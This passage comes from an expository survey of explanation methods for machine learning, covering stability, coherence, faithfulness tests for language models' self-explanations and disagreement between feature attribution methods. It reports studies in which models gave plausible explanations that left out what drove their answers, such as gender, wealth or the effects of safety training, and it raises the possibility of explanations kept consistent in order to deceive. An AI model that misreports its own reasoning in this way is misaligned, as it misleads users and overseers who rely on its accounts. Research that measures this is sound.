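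This dependence limits the measures as tests of faithfulness. If a model trained on the OpenXAI dataset uses features C and D, an explanation that names their close correlates A and B will predict most of its outputs, so it can score well on both measures. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the explanations name the features the model uses, though a low score does show that they are a poor guide to its predictions, unless the score is low because too few explanations are repeated.

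### Stability

Two explanations can be very different without being contradictory, so researchers also test how much explanations vary. Stability can mean that repeated runs on one input give similar explanations, or that similar inputs get similar explanations.

LIME can be unstable across runs because it generates variants of the input at random. The loan model shows how large the effect can be in a very small run. Suppose LIME fits a linear model, with no limit on the number of features, to only five records:

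| Records in the run, in the order HUDQ | H | U | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111, 0111, 0011, 0101, 0110 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1111, 1011, 0011, 1001, 1010 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Each linear model fits its five scores exactly, yet one attributes the whole joint effect to the applicant's short history and the other to her utilisation. In practice LIME uses many more variants, which reduces the difference between runs. Any difference that remains comes from the method, because the model being explained and the input have not changed.

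Differences between the explanations of similar inputs are harder to interpret. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, describe tests that compare such explanations as tests of coherence. They note that dissimilar explanations count as a contradiction only if we assume that an explanation should also apply to nearby inputs.

This assumption fails when the model changes abruptly. Suppose a lender's model uses one set of rules for incomes below £30,000 and another for incomes above it. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a pound may need completely different explanations, and the same explanation would mislead at least one of them. The loan model has a similar jump. If the applicant had low utilisation, the gradient for her short history would be 0 instead of 4.

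A useless method can also be perfectly stable, for example by giving every input the same attribution. A fairer test would compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. If the explanation changes much more, the method is probably at fault.

Sokol and Flach also want explanations of the same input to be comparable across models and training runs, because they think explanations should ideally reflect the phenomenon being modelled and not an artefact of one model. This requirement would suit a doctor who wants to learn about pneumonia, but it is wrong for checking a particular model. Two models can give the same prediction for different reasons, and faithful explanations should show the difference.

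### Fit with prior knowledge

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence treats coherence as central to how people judge explanations. As Miller describes it, the theory has seven principles for how an explanation relates to what someone already believes. People are more likely to accept an explanation that is consistent with their prior beliefs. Other things being equal, they also prefer explanations that are simpler (citing fewer causes) and more general (accounting for more events).

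Read and Marcus-Newhall tested the predictions about simplicity and generality. In one of their stories, a woman has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which accounts for all three symptoms, to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

That preference could be ordinary reasoning about probability, since three separate causes are unlikely to occur together. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling some participants how common each disease was, in cases where the combination was more probable than the single cause. They still tended to choose the single cause, though less strongly than participants without these figures. The combination had to be much more probable before people chose it. The bias weakened further when Lombrozo gave participants the probability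 of the combination directly.

These experiments support the predictions about simplicity and generality more directly than the claim about prior beliefs. They also concern which explanations people prefer, not which are true. Another experiment that Miller reports shows how easily the two can differ. Preston and Epley gave people an unfamiliar finding from psychology and asked one group to list observations it could explain, and another to list observations that could explain it. Both groups rated the finding as more probable than a control group did, although they had received no new evidence.

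Miller concludes that coherence, simplicity and generality matter at least as much as likelihood, and he suggests considering them alongside or even above likelihood when an explanation is meant to build trust. This advice is risky for explanations of models, because a lender could win an applicant's trust with a simple, familiar explanation that is false.

Sokol and Flach note that users usually don't care about the reasoning behind a prediction they expected, and that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their beliefs. They think an explanation should agree with the user's understanding only as long as that understanding is correct. It should also tell users something new, because an explanation that only repeats what they already know is of little use.

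### Whether coherence can replace correctness

Jacovi and colleagues define a successful explanation by its effect on the user's mental model, which is the user's understanding of how the system came to behave as it did. An explanation succeeds if further examples of the system's behaviour do not contradict this understanding. This criterion differs from fit with prior beliefs because the user's understanding has to match what the system does.

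They give several reasons for using this test instead of correctness. People seek explanations to help them generalise and predict. Explanations that are both readable and completely faithful are probably unattainable, and we usually can't establish the true reasons for a complex model's output. We also accept explanations from each other without proof that they are correct. On this view, faithfulness is useful because it helps users form a coherent understanding, but it is not strictly necessary.

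Jacovi and colleagues do not consider a contradiction a failure if the user can revise their understanding and test it again, so they want explanations to be interactive. They also want explanations to include more causal information, because users fill gaps with assumptions. A feature attribution, for example, does not specify what the outcome is compared with. An applicant who is told only the names of two problems may assume that those two alone would have led to a denial, and she would learn that she was wrong if someone else with both were approved.

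Two of these researchers, Jacovi and Goldberg, had argued in 2020 that tests of faithfulness should involve no human judgement of explanation quality. The positions are compatible, because the earlier paper is about whether an explanation is true of the model and the later one is about whether it informs someone. An experiment that Miller describes suggests that correctness also affects how well an explanation informs people. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best mental models, although they took more effort to use. Complete but incorrect explanations also improved understanding but reduced trust.

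The argument for coherence is weakest when a model relies on a spurious feature. For the car classifier that responds to the highway in the background, the explanation "it recognises the shape of the car" is false, but it fits both what users expect and the model's behaviour on every photograph of a car on a highway. If one photograph in a thousand shows a car somewhere else, a user who checks 100 photographs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such photograph. Even a user who sees the classifier miss one of these cars may take it for an ordinary mistake. The faithful explanation, that the classifier responds to the road, should clash with what users expect, because their expectation is wrong.

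Jacovi and colleagues could reply that the user has not searched enough. A photograph of an empty highway, or of a car in a field, would show that the explanation is false, and they recommend exploring such contrasts. But they leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. The user also needs a reason to try an empty highway, which a faithful explanation provides. Correctness is therefore hard to do without when the examples at hand contain no contradiction.

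Some of the conflict with prior knowledge disappears if we distinguish beliefs about the world from beliefs about the model. Zukerman points out that an explanation can report that a model's output contradicts accepted knowledge and still be coherent with that knowledge. A doctor can accept that the pneumonia model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma without accepting that asthma protects them. The doctor does have to give up the belief that the model had learned sound medicine. An attribution alone doesn't make this distinction, so someone who knows the subject has to add that the model's reason is bad.

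Coherence with prior knowledge is a safer guide when used to choose among faithful explanations. Miller similarly describes using coherence, simplicity and generality to help select from the most likely causes. The loan applicant's denial has two correct explanations of the same length, since H and U were sufficient together with either D or Q. If she knows about her delinquency but has forgotten the inquiries, the lender can give her the explanation with D, which she will recognise, without telling her anything false.

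## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will usually write a self-explanation that is fluent, relevant and free of contradictions. These qualities don't show that the explanation describes what produced the answer, because the model learned to explain from text that people wrote.

Methods for improving self-explanations can ignore whether the explanations are faithful. Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, scored explanations on coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy, and trained models to prefer high-scoring ones. When a model answered a question wrongly on every attempt, they gave its original version the correct answer, asked it to argue for that answer, and used the argument as the preferred explanation. This rewards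 arguing well for an answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, wrote a scoring guide that covers coherence and plausibility but leaves out fidelity, because they wanted it to suit any explanation, including those written by people. An explanation can score high on either scheme and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

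### Editing the input

A simple test of faithfulness is to change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Change one part of the question and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, read the new explanation. If it does not mention the changed part, count it as unfaithful.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

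Atanasova and colleagues automated the test in 2023 with a helper model that inserts words into the input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) list its limitations in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The inserted words may shift the tested model's focus to another part of the input, so an explanation that doesn't mention them could still be accurate. Checking for the exact words also misses paraphrases. The test can also be too lenient, since an explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass.

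A related test adds a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test works poorly on current models because hints now rarely change their answers. The test therefore finds few failures, whether or not the explanations have improved.

### Predicting the model's other answers

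Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Using new questions matters because an explanation often gives away the answer to the original one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for free-text explanations, and Mayne and colleagues applied a version of it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

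1. Give the model a record, such as a patient's, and ask it for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
2. Find another record in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Ask a second language model to predict the first model's answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Compare both predictions with the answer the first model actually gives.

If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and a₁ its accuracy with them, then

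normalised simulatability gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is one third, because they eliminate a third of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictor models. Explanations from every model tested helped the predictors, with gains between 11 and 36.5 per cent. The average gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes records but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Part of the shortfall from 100 per cent comes from randomness in the models' answers, which no explanation could overcome. For Qwen3-32B, they estimated that a perfect predictor would gain 77.8 per cent, compared with the measured gain of 35.6 per cent.

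The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve and kill the men, although anyone who believed its stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

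The predictors in this study were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same kind of task, explanations raised the accuracy of language models by about 15 percentage points for strong predictors and 30 for weak ones. On the questions people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

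Self-explanations can also be less useful than feature attributions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two by having a language model predict the answers of three small models to reading-comprehension questions. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points. A fixed template quoting the sentence that an attribution method rated most influential raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. When another language model reworded the attribution results more fluently, the improvement was only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

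Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, so it is not strictly a post-hoc explanation. In the reading-comprehension study, it improved predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 points, far more than explanations written afterwards. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, however, the two were about equally useful to language-model predictors. Reasoning written before the answer may still be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) estimated which answers small models favoured before they wrote any reasoning. On common-sense questions, when one of these models favoured an answer more strongly, its reasoning was shorter and supported that answer more often. Some of this reasoning may therefore be closer to a justification than to a record of how the model decided.

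### Comparing the cited concepts with their real effects

Matton and colleagues also developed a test that covers all the main concepts in a question, such as a job candidate's age or a patient's symptoms:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question.
2. The helper rewrites the question several times, each time removing or changing one concept.
3. The researchers put every version to the model under test 50 times and estimate how much each change shifts its answers.
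4. The helper checks how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence.
5. The researchers correlate the effects with the citation rates.

In symbols, with x for the question and x′ for a version in which concept C has another value,

effect(C) = average over x′ of KL(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

faithfulness = corr over concepts of (effect, citation rate)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The faithfulness score is near 1 if the explanations cite influential concepts often and the others rarely.

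In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
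| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation across these three rows is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, because their statistical model pools information from other questions to compensate for the few concepts in each. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, the model often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hid this.

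They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 per cent credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, and newer models have since replaced all three. The patterns behind the scores are more informative. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the apparent effect of safety training. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it.

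Mayne and colleagues found less evidence of hidden bias. When language models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex, race or age did not. The two findings are compatible because researchers had designed the social-bias questions to elicit explanations that hide bias.

Like occlusion, changing one concept at a time misses the influence of two concepts when either is enough for the answer, so the test would give a low score to an explanation that correctly cited both. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by allowing two features to change together. They also use real records, because rewriting breast cancer cases with Matton and colleagues' method produced some that made no medical sense.

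### Whether plausible explanations were more faithful

Chen and colleagues measured plausibility and simulatability on the same explanations. For each question, they collected four explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people rated how plausible each was. The researchers also measured each explanation's precision, the share of related questions on which the answer a reader inferred from the explanation matched the model's answer. Plausibility and precision were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.01. Noise in the ratings doesn't seem to account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39.

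GPT-4 gave a plausible explanation for one answer that did not predict its answer to a similar question. It said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find there.

This is direct evidence that plausibility did not track faithfulness, as far as simulatability measures it, but it comes from 2023 models. The 2026 results are consistent with it. Explanations made people much more confident but not much more accurate, and more fluent wording did not make attributions more useful. Plausibility and faithfulness can occur together, as they did for LIME on two of ERASER's datasets, but plausibility alone is a poor reason to trust a self-explanation.

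### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another, whereas faithfulness concerns the process inside the model. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. It could even have learned to keep its explanations consistent in order to deceive. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

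They support the objection by running existing tests on the same 11 open models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. On one task, 65 per cent of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations counted as faithful under the edit test, but only 1 per cent did under the planted-hint test. Some of that gap is expected, because the edit test used explanations written after the answer and the hint test used reasoning written before it. The results for GPT-2 are more troubling, because this much weaker model scored 100 per cent on the hint test simply by ignoring the hints.

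Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal workings. CC-SHAP can also miss a false explanation. If a lender's model relied on a delinquency and then wrote that the delinquency had not mattered, the two patterns could still match because both the answer and the explanation could depend heavily on the same word.

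One reply is that failing these tests is informative even if passing them proves little. The objection itself treats self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, and we can see that gender influenced GPT-3.5's choice of nurse, and that its explanations left this out, without examining the model's internals.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The simulatability gain fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider lacks, because the replacements should have worked equally well if self-explanations were only plausible stories built around an answer. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of what helped the predictors did not depend on self-knowledge.

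How much the objection matters also depends on what the explanation claims. "Your delinquency counted against you" is a claim about how the output depends on the input, and researchers can test it by changing the input. "I first added up your debts and then compared them with your income" describes internal steps, and a model could give the same answers without taking them. A loan applicant may need only the first kind of claim, but someone checking a model for deception needs more. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport its reasoning.

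## How often feature attribution methods disagree

For the loan applicant, the gradient and occlusion rank short history and high utilisation first, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients rank delinquency and inquiries first. Attributions of real models also conflict often, but the reported frequency depends heavily on how researchers count conflicts.

### What counts as disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) said they had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine-learning groups, so the 84 per cent applies to regular users of these methods, not to data scientists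 in general.

All but one of the 25 people thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods, since LIME gives coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives shares of a score. They looked instead at whether two explanations had the same top features (21 people), the same signs (19) and the same order among the top features (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score.

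Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, for all of which lower values mean stronger disagreement. Four of them compare the top-k features of two explanations a and b. The simplest is

feature agreement = |top-k(a) ∩ top-k(b)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two measures compare the explanations on any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

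Here are the six measures for the loan applicant's gradient vector (4, 4, 3, 2.5) and Shapley vector (2, 2, 3, 2.5):

| Measure | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 (all features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | – | – | −0.78 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | – | – | 0.33 |

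Sign agreement equals feature agreement here because every attribution is positive. Only two of the six feature pairs have the same order in both vectors: D is above Q, and H and U are tied. Feature agreement rises to 1 at k = 4 only because both lists then contain all four features.

The agreement expected by chance also differs between these measures. If two methods ranked n features at random, feature agreement would average k/n, rank agreement 1/n, pairwise rank agreement about 0.5 and rank correlation 0. A feature agreement of 0.7 may therefore be closer to chance than a rank agreement of 0.3.

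### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four kinds of data:

| Data | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants, rated high or low risk of reoffending | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | 20 | the same four |
| AG News: 127,600 sentences from news articles, sorted by topic | words | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word |
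| Photographs of objects | pixels or regions | ResNet-18, an image network |

They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The tree models have no gradients, so they could use only LIME and KernelSHAP on them. For methods that involve sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement. They called a disagreement non-trivial if fewer than 75 per cent of features agreed or the rank correlation was below 0.5.

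The COMPAS analysis set k to 5. Feature agreement is not very informative at that setting, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. Rank correlation is more informative, and for the neural network it varied widely between defendants. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 had negative correlations for several defendants.

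The methods disagreed more on text. With k = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings would score about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance but put few words in the same position. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

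On images, some methods agreed closely and others hardly at all. LIME and KernelSHAP, which attributed the network's output to regions that followed the outlines of objects, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods attributed the output to individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods disagreed about as strongly.

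Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features could explain this contrast. That is plausible, since a photograph contains only a few outlined objects to rank but many thousands of pixels, but the comparison doesn't establish it because the methods changed along with the features. The text results give the explanation some support. The gradient methods agreed fairly well on text, while KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other five methods, including LIME, was only 0.11. Neither family of methods therefore seems inherently prone to agreement or disagreement.

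### Related methods agree more

Across the tabular models, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages such gradients. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies gradients by a distance. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed with each other, even on logistic regression. These results fit the theoretical work of Han and colleagues, who found that some pairs of methods approximate the model in more similar ways than others.

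Research on software has found a similar pattern. *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (Roy, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) studied disagreement between explanations of defect predictions, in which a model flags files that probably contain bugs. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem using a gradient-boosting model and data from Java projects such as Lucene and Hive. It compared LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, a method that sets features to their actual values one at a time and records each change in the output. SHAP and BreakDown agreed most, and LIME and BreakDown least. The researchers suspect this is because SHAP's and BreakDown's attributions each add up to the model's output, while LIME's need not.

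Methods that estimate the same quantity should agree most closely. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested this on models that make predictions from relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Two ways of estimating Shapley values often ranked the columns identically, especially near the top of the ranking.

Methods that share a name can still rank words quite differently. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared two methods called SHAP on language models. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, whereas Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between Grad-SHAP and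 Deep-SHAP was 0.28, so they ordered about 64 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with an expected 50 per cent for random orders.

### More complex models and harder tasks

Neely and colleagues explained 500 test examples from each of five datasets. They trained two kinds of model on each, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions) and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Leaving out closely related pairs and attention, the average tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These are some of the results for film reviews and for pairs of questions that the model had to recognise as duplicates:

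| Methods compared | Reviews, BiLSTM | Reviews, DistilBERT | Question pairs, BiLSTM | Question pairs, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Related methods (the first two rows) still agreed moderately on DistilBERT, but the others barely agreed. On the BiLSTM, agreement was also much lower for tasks with two texts than for tasks with one. Neely and colleagues point out that importance is harder to define in tasks with two texts. If two words contradict each other, it is unclear which matters more.

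The two models differ in design as well as size, so this comparison can't show that complexity itself causes disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found a weaker trend in the same direction, with disagreement for the neural network similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. Disagreement was similar for the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees.

Later studies of language models also find disagreement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that none of the established attribution methods it tested correlated with one another on a transformer. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on an older and a more recent classifier of the BERT family, and tried to trace the methods' inconsistencies to preferences for certain words and positions. Agreement also varied by task in the study of relational databases, where most methods agreed well when the model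 predicted a number but markedly less when it predicted a class.

The evidence that more features cause more disagreement is weaker. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features allow more possible rankings. The rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. They also tested two larger tables, one with 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement. The chance levels of these two measures do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods on the largest table.

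### How the measure affects the result

Rank agreement is very strict. In an example from the 2026 study by Roy and colleagues, LIME and SHAP name the same five features for a file:

| Feature | LIME rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum number of paths | 2 | 3 |
| Mean number of paths | 3 | 4 |
| Added lines | 4 | 5 |
| Deleted lines | 5 | 2 |

The methods differ only in where they rank deleted lines, and they put the other four features in the same order. Moving deleted lines up to second place pushes three features down by one, so rank agreement is only 0.2. Pairwise rank agreement is 0.7, and feature agreement is 1. Krishna and colleagues also tested a version of rank agreement that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which would be 0.76 here. They found less disagreement on COMPAS with this version than with the strict one.

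This strictness affects how to interpret Roy and colleagues' finding that, among features both methods place in the top k, conflicts over rank are far more common than conflicts over sign. A feature has many possible ranks but usually only two signs, so chance alone would produce more rank conflicts. Sign conflicts may be more serious for a user. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

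The effect of k also depends on the measure. In Krishna and colleagues' results, rank agreement fell as k grew. Random rankings would have the same expected rank agreement at every k, so the decline means the methods agreed more about first place than about fifth. In the study of relational databases, agreement rose with k for regression models. The two trends are compatible because that study used a measure based on the distance between ranks, which treats all features outside the top k as tied.

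Some studies use other formulas for the overlap between top features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The Jaccard distance divides by the number of features that appear in either list, not by k. Two lists of five that share three features have a feature agreement of 0.6 but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.43, which is a distance of 0.57. Percentages from studies that use different formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

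### One method with different settings

Even two explanations from the same method can disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares five runs of SHAP on the same input, because SHAP's random sampling makes some variation inevitable. Extra samples can reduce this variation, but not disagreement caused by settings that change what the method measures.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They overwrote one patch of an image at a time and scored the patch by how far the network's probability of water fell in the rest of the area it had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means it interfered. They kept the network and this procedure fixed but varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them.

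In scenes with wide rivers, changing only what replaced each 32-by-32-pixel patch reversed the explanation. Filling the patches with the average value of dry land produced scores in which water supported the prediction and land interfered with it. Shuffling the pixels within each patch gave the opposite result. Filling the patches with the lowest value in the image gave mostly positive scores everywhere, with higher scores for land than for water. Water is dark on radar, so this replacement adds something like a false patch of water to dry land.

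The size and shape of the patches also affected the scores. Larger patches received larger scores because they removed more of the image. A narrow river could get one score from a patch that followed its banks and a different score from a large square patch that also covered the land beside it.

Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test on 44 images, measuring the overlap between the predicted and actual flood (maximum 1). With the lowest-value maps, the overlap stayed near 0.8 at first and dropped sharply only once the deletion reached the water, so the regions these maps ranked highest were not the ones the network needed most. With the land-average maps, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30 per cent of deletions in the wide-river scenes, and to about the same level within the first 10 per cent in scenes with only tiny spots of water. In the other three kinds of scene, the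 land-average maps ranked land above water and did much worse.

No replacement was the most faithful in every scene. The test itself also needed a replacement. For water, it used the average value of the land in the image, much as the land-average maps do, which may have favoured those maps.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. They recruited 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, about half of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs that conflicted strongly, so this figure does not estimate how common disagreement is, but it does suggest that their measures match what people see as disagreement.

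When participants noticed a conflict, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38 per cent of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts that involved it, but the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7 per cent. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or a more recent paper (33 per cent).
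- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. People who choose by intuition are more likely to pick plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. Participants from universities relied on intuition more often than those from industry (40 versus 26 per cent), while industry participants more often cited a method's theory or publication.

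The researchers then asked participants about disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had seen explanations disagree, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. Seven of the 14 resolved conflicts by rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or one with well-documented software. Five had no clear way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

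## Why feature attribution methods disagree

Explanations can conflict even when all of them are correct, because methods may differ in which altered inputs they use, how they divide joint effects, or how they fill in absent features. Practitioners who always choose a favourite method when explanations conflict are treating the other methods as mistaken, even though they may be correct.

### One procedure behind eight methods

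Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear function in some neighbourhood of the input. A neighbourhood here is a set of altered inputs, together with how much each one counts. Each method returns the weights of the linear function g that minimises

E over ξ of ℓ(s, g, x, ξ)

where s is the model, x is the input, ξ is a random alteration of it, and ℓ is a loss that measures how far apart s and g are on the altered input. The loss compares either their scores or their gradients.

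| Method | Altered inputs | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, shrinking to nothing | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | gradients |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous features | Gaussian noise around the input | scores |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole line from zero to the input | gradients |
| Gradient multiplied by input | the last stretch of that line | gradients |
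| LIME | features switched off at random, with more weight near the input | scores |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off at random, with weights from the Shapley formula | scores |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | scores |

This account doesn't cover some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT. The result also doesn't show that a user would choose any of these neighbourhoods. With enough freedom to choose the neighbourhood and the loss, we could present many calculations as a best fit, and Han and colleagues had to specify a suitable loss for occlusion.

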